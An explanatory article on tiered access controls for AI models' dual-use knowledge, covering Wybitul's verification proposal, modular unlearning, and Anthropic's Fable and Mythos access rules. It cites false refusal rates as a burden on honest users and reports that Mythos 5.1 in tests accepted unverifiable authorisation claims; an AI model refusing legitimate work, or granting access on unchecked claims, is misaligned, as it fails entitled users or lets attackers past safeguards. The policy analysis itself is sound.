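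He proposes leaving the decision to access rules. Experts divide sensitive knowledge into categories and choose a form of verification for each. In his example, basic biology is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. Identity checks cost less than $2 per user. A classifier assigns each answer to a category, and the system checks whether the user has permission to see it.

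Wybitul argues that this can only improve matters for requests the model would otherwise refuse, because users can still accept the refusal or get verified instead. This depends on the checks being strict enough to stop most attackers. For requests the model currently answers, the rules burden honest users. Wybitul considers that burden acceptable for pathogens even if the classifier is so crude that it demands verification for all 0.85% of requests. For comparison, he cites a false refusal rate of about 0.5% for an existing safety filter. The proposal is conceptual, and he reports no trial of it.

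Verification has to happen outside the conversation, because a user can type anything. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, in tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

Developers could enforce the rules with separate models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes two versions of a model, one with a dual-use ability and one without, where approved users get the first through a secure connection. Forgetting could produce the version without the ability. But if users can have permission for any combination of ten categories, the developer would need 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions. Wybitul makes a so far theoretical proposal to store each category in its own removable part of a single model, using the distillation and gradient-routing methods that researchers developed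 for unlearning.

The two Claude models share one set of weights but have different filters, which avoids the problem of multiple versions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives some of the rules. Anyone can use Fable 5.1 to find weaknesses in source code, but the system redirects requests for programs that exploit them. In the life sciences, Fable 5.1 answers many more elementary and medical questions than Fable 5 did at launch, and sends research questions to an Opus model. Vetted scientists can use Mythos 5.1 for professional research through an access programme.

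These rules still have to define each category, who qualifies and what counts as proof, and "elementary biology" has borderline cases like any other category. But a user who is refused access can apply for it, and the company can change the rule without retraining the model. The proof is also only a proxy, because a biosafety certificate shows that a scientist has had the right training but reveals little about what she intends to do. Some honest scientists can't get one because, as Wybitul notes, some certificates don't exist in every country. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organisations could use it, so an equally qualified virologist in Nairobi had to use an Opus model instead.
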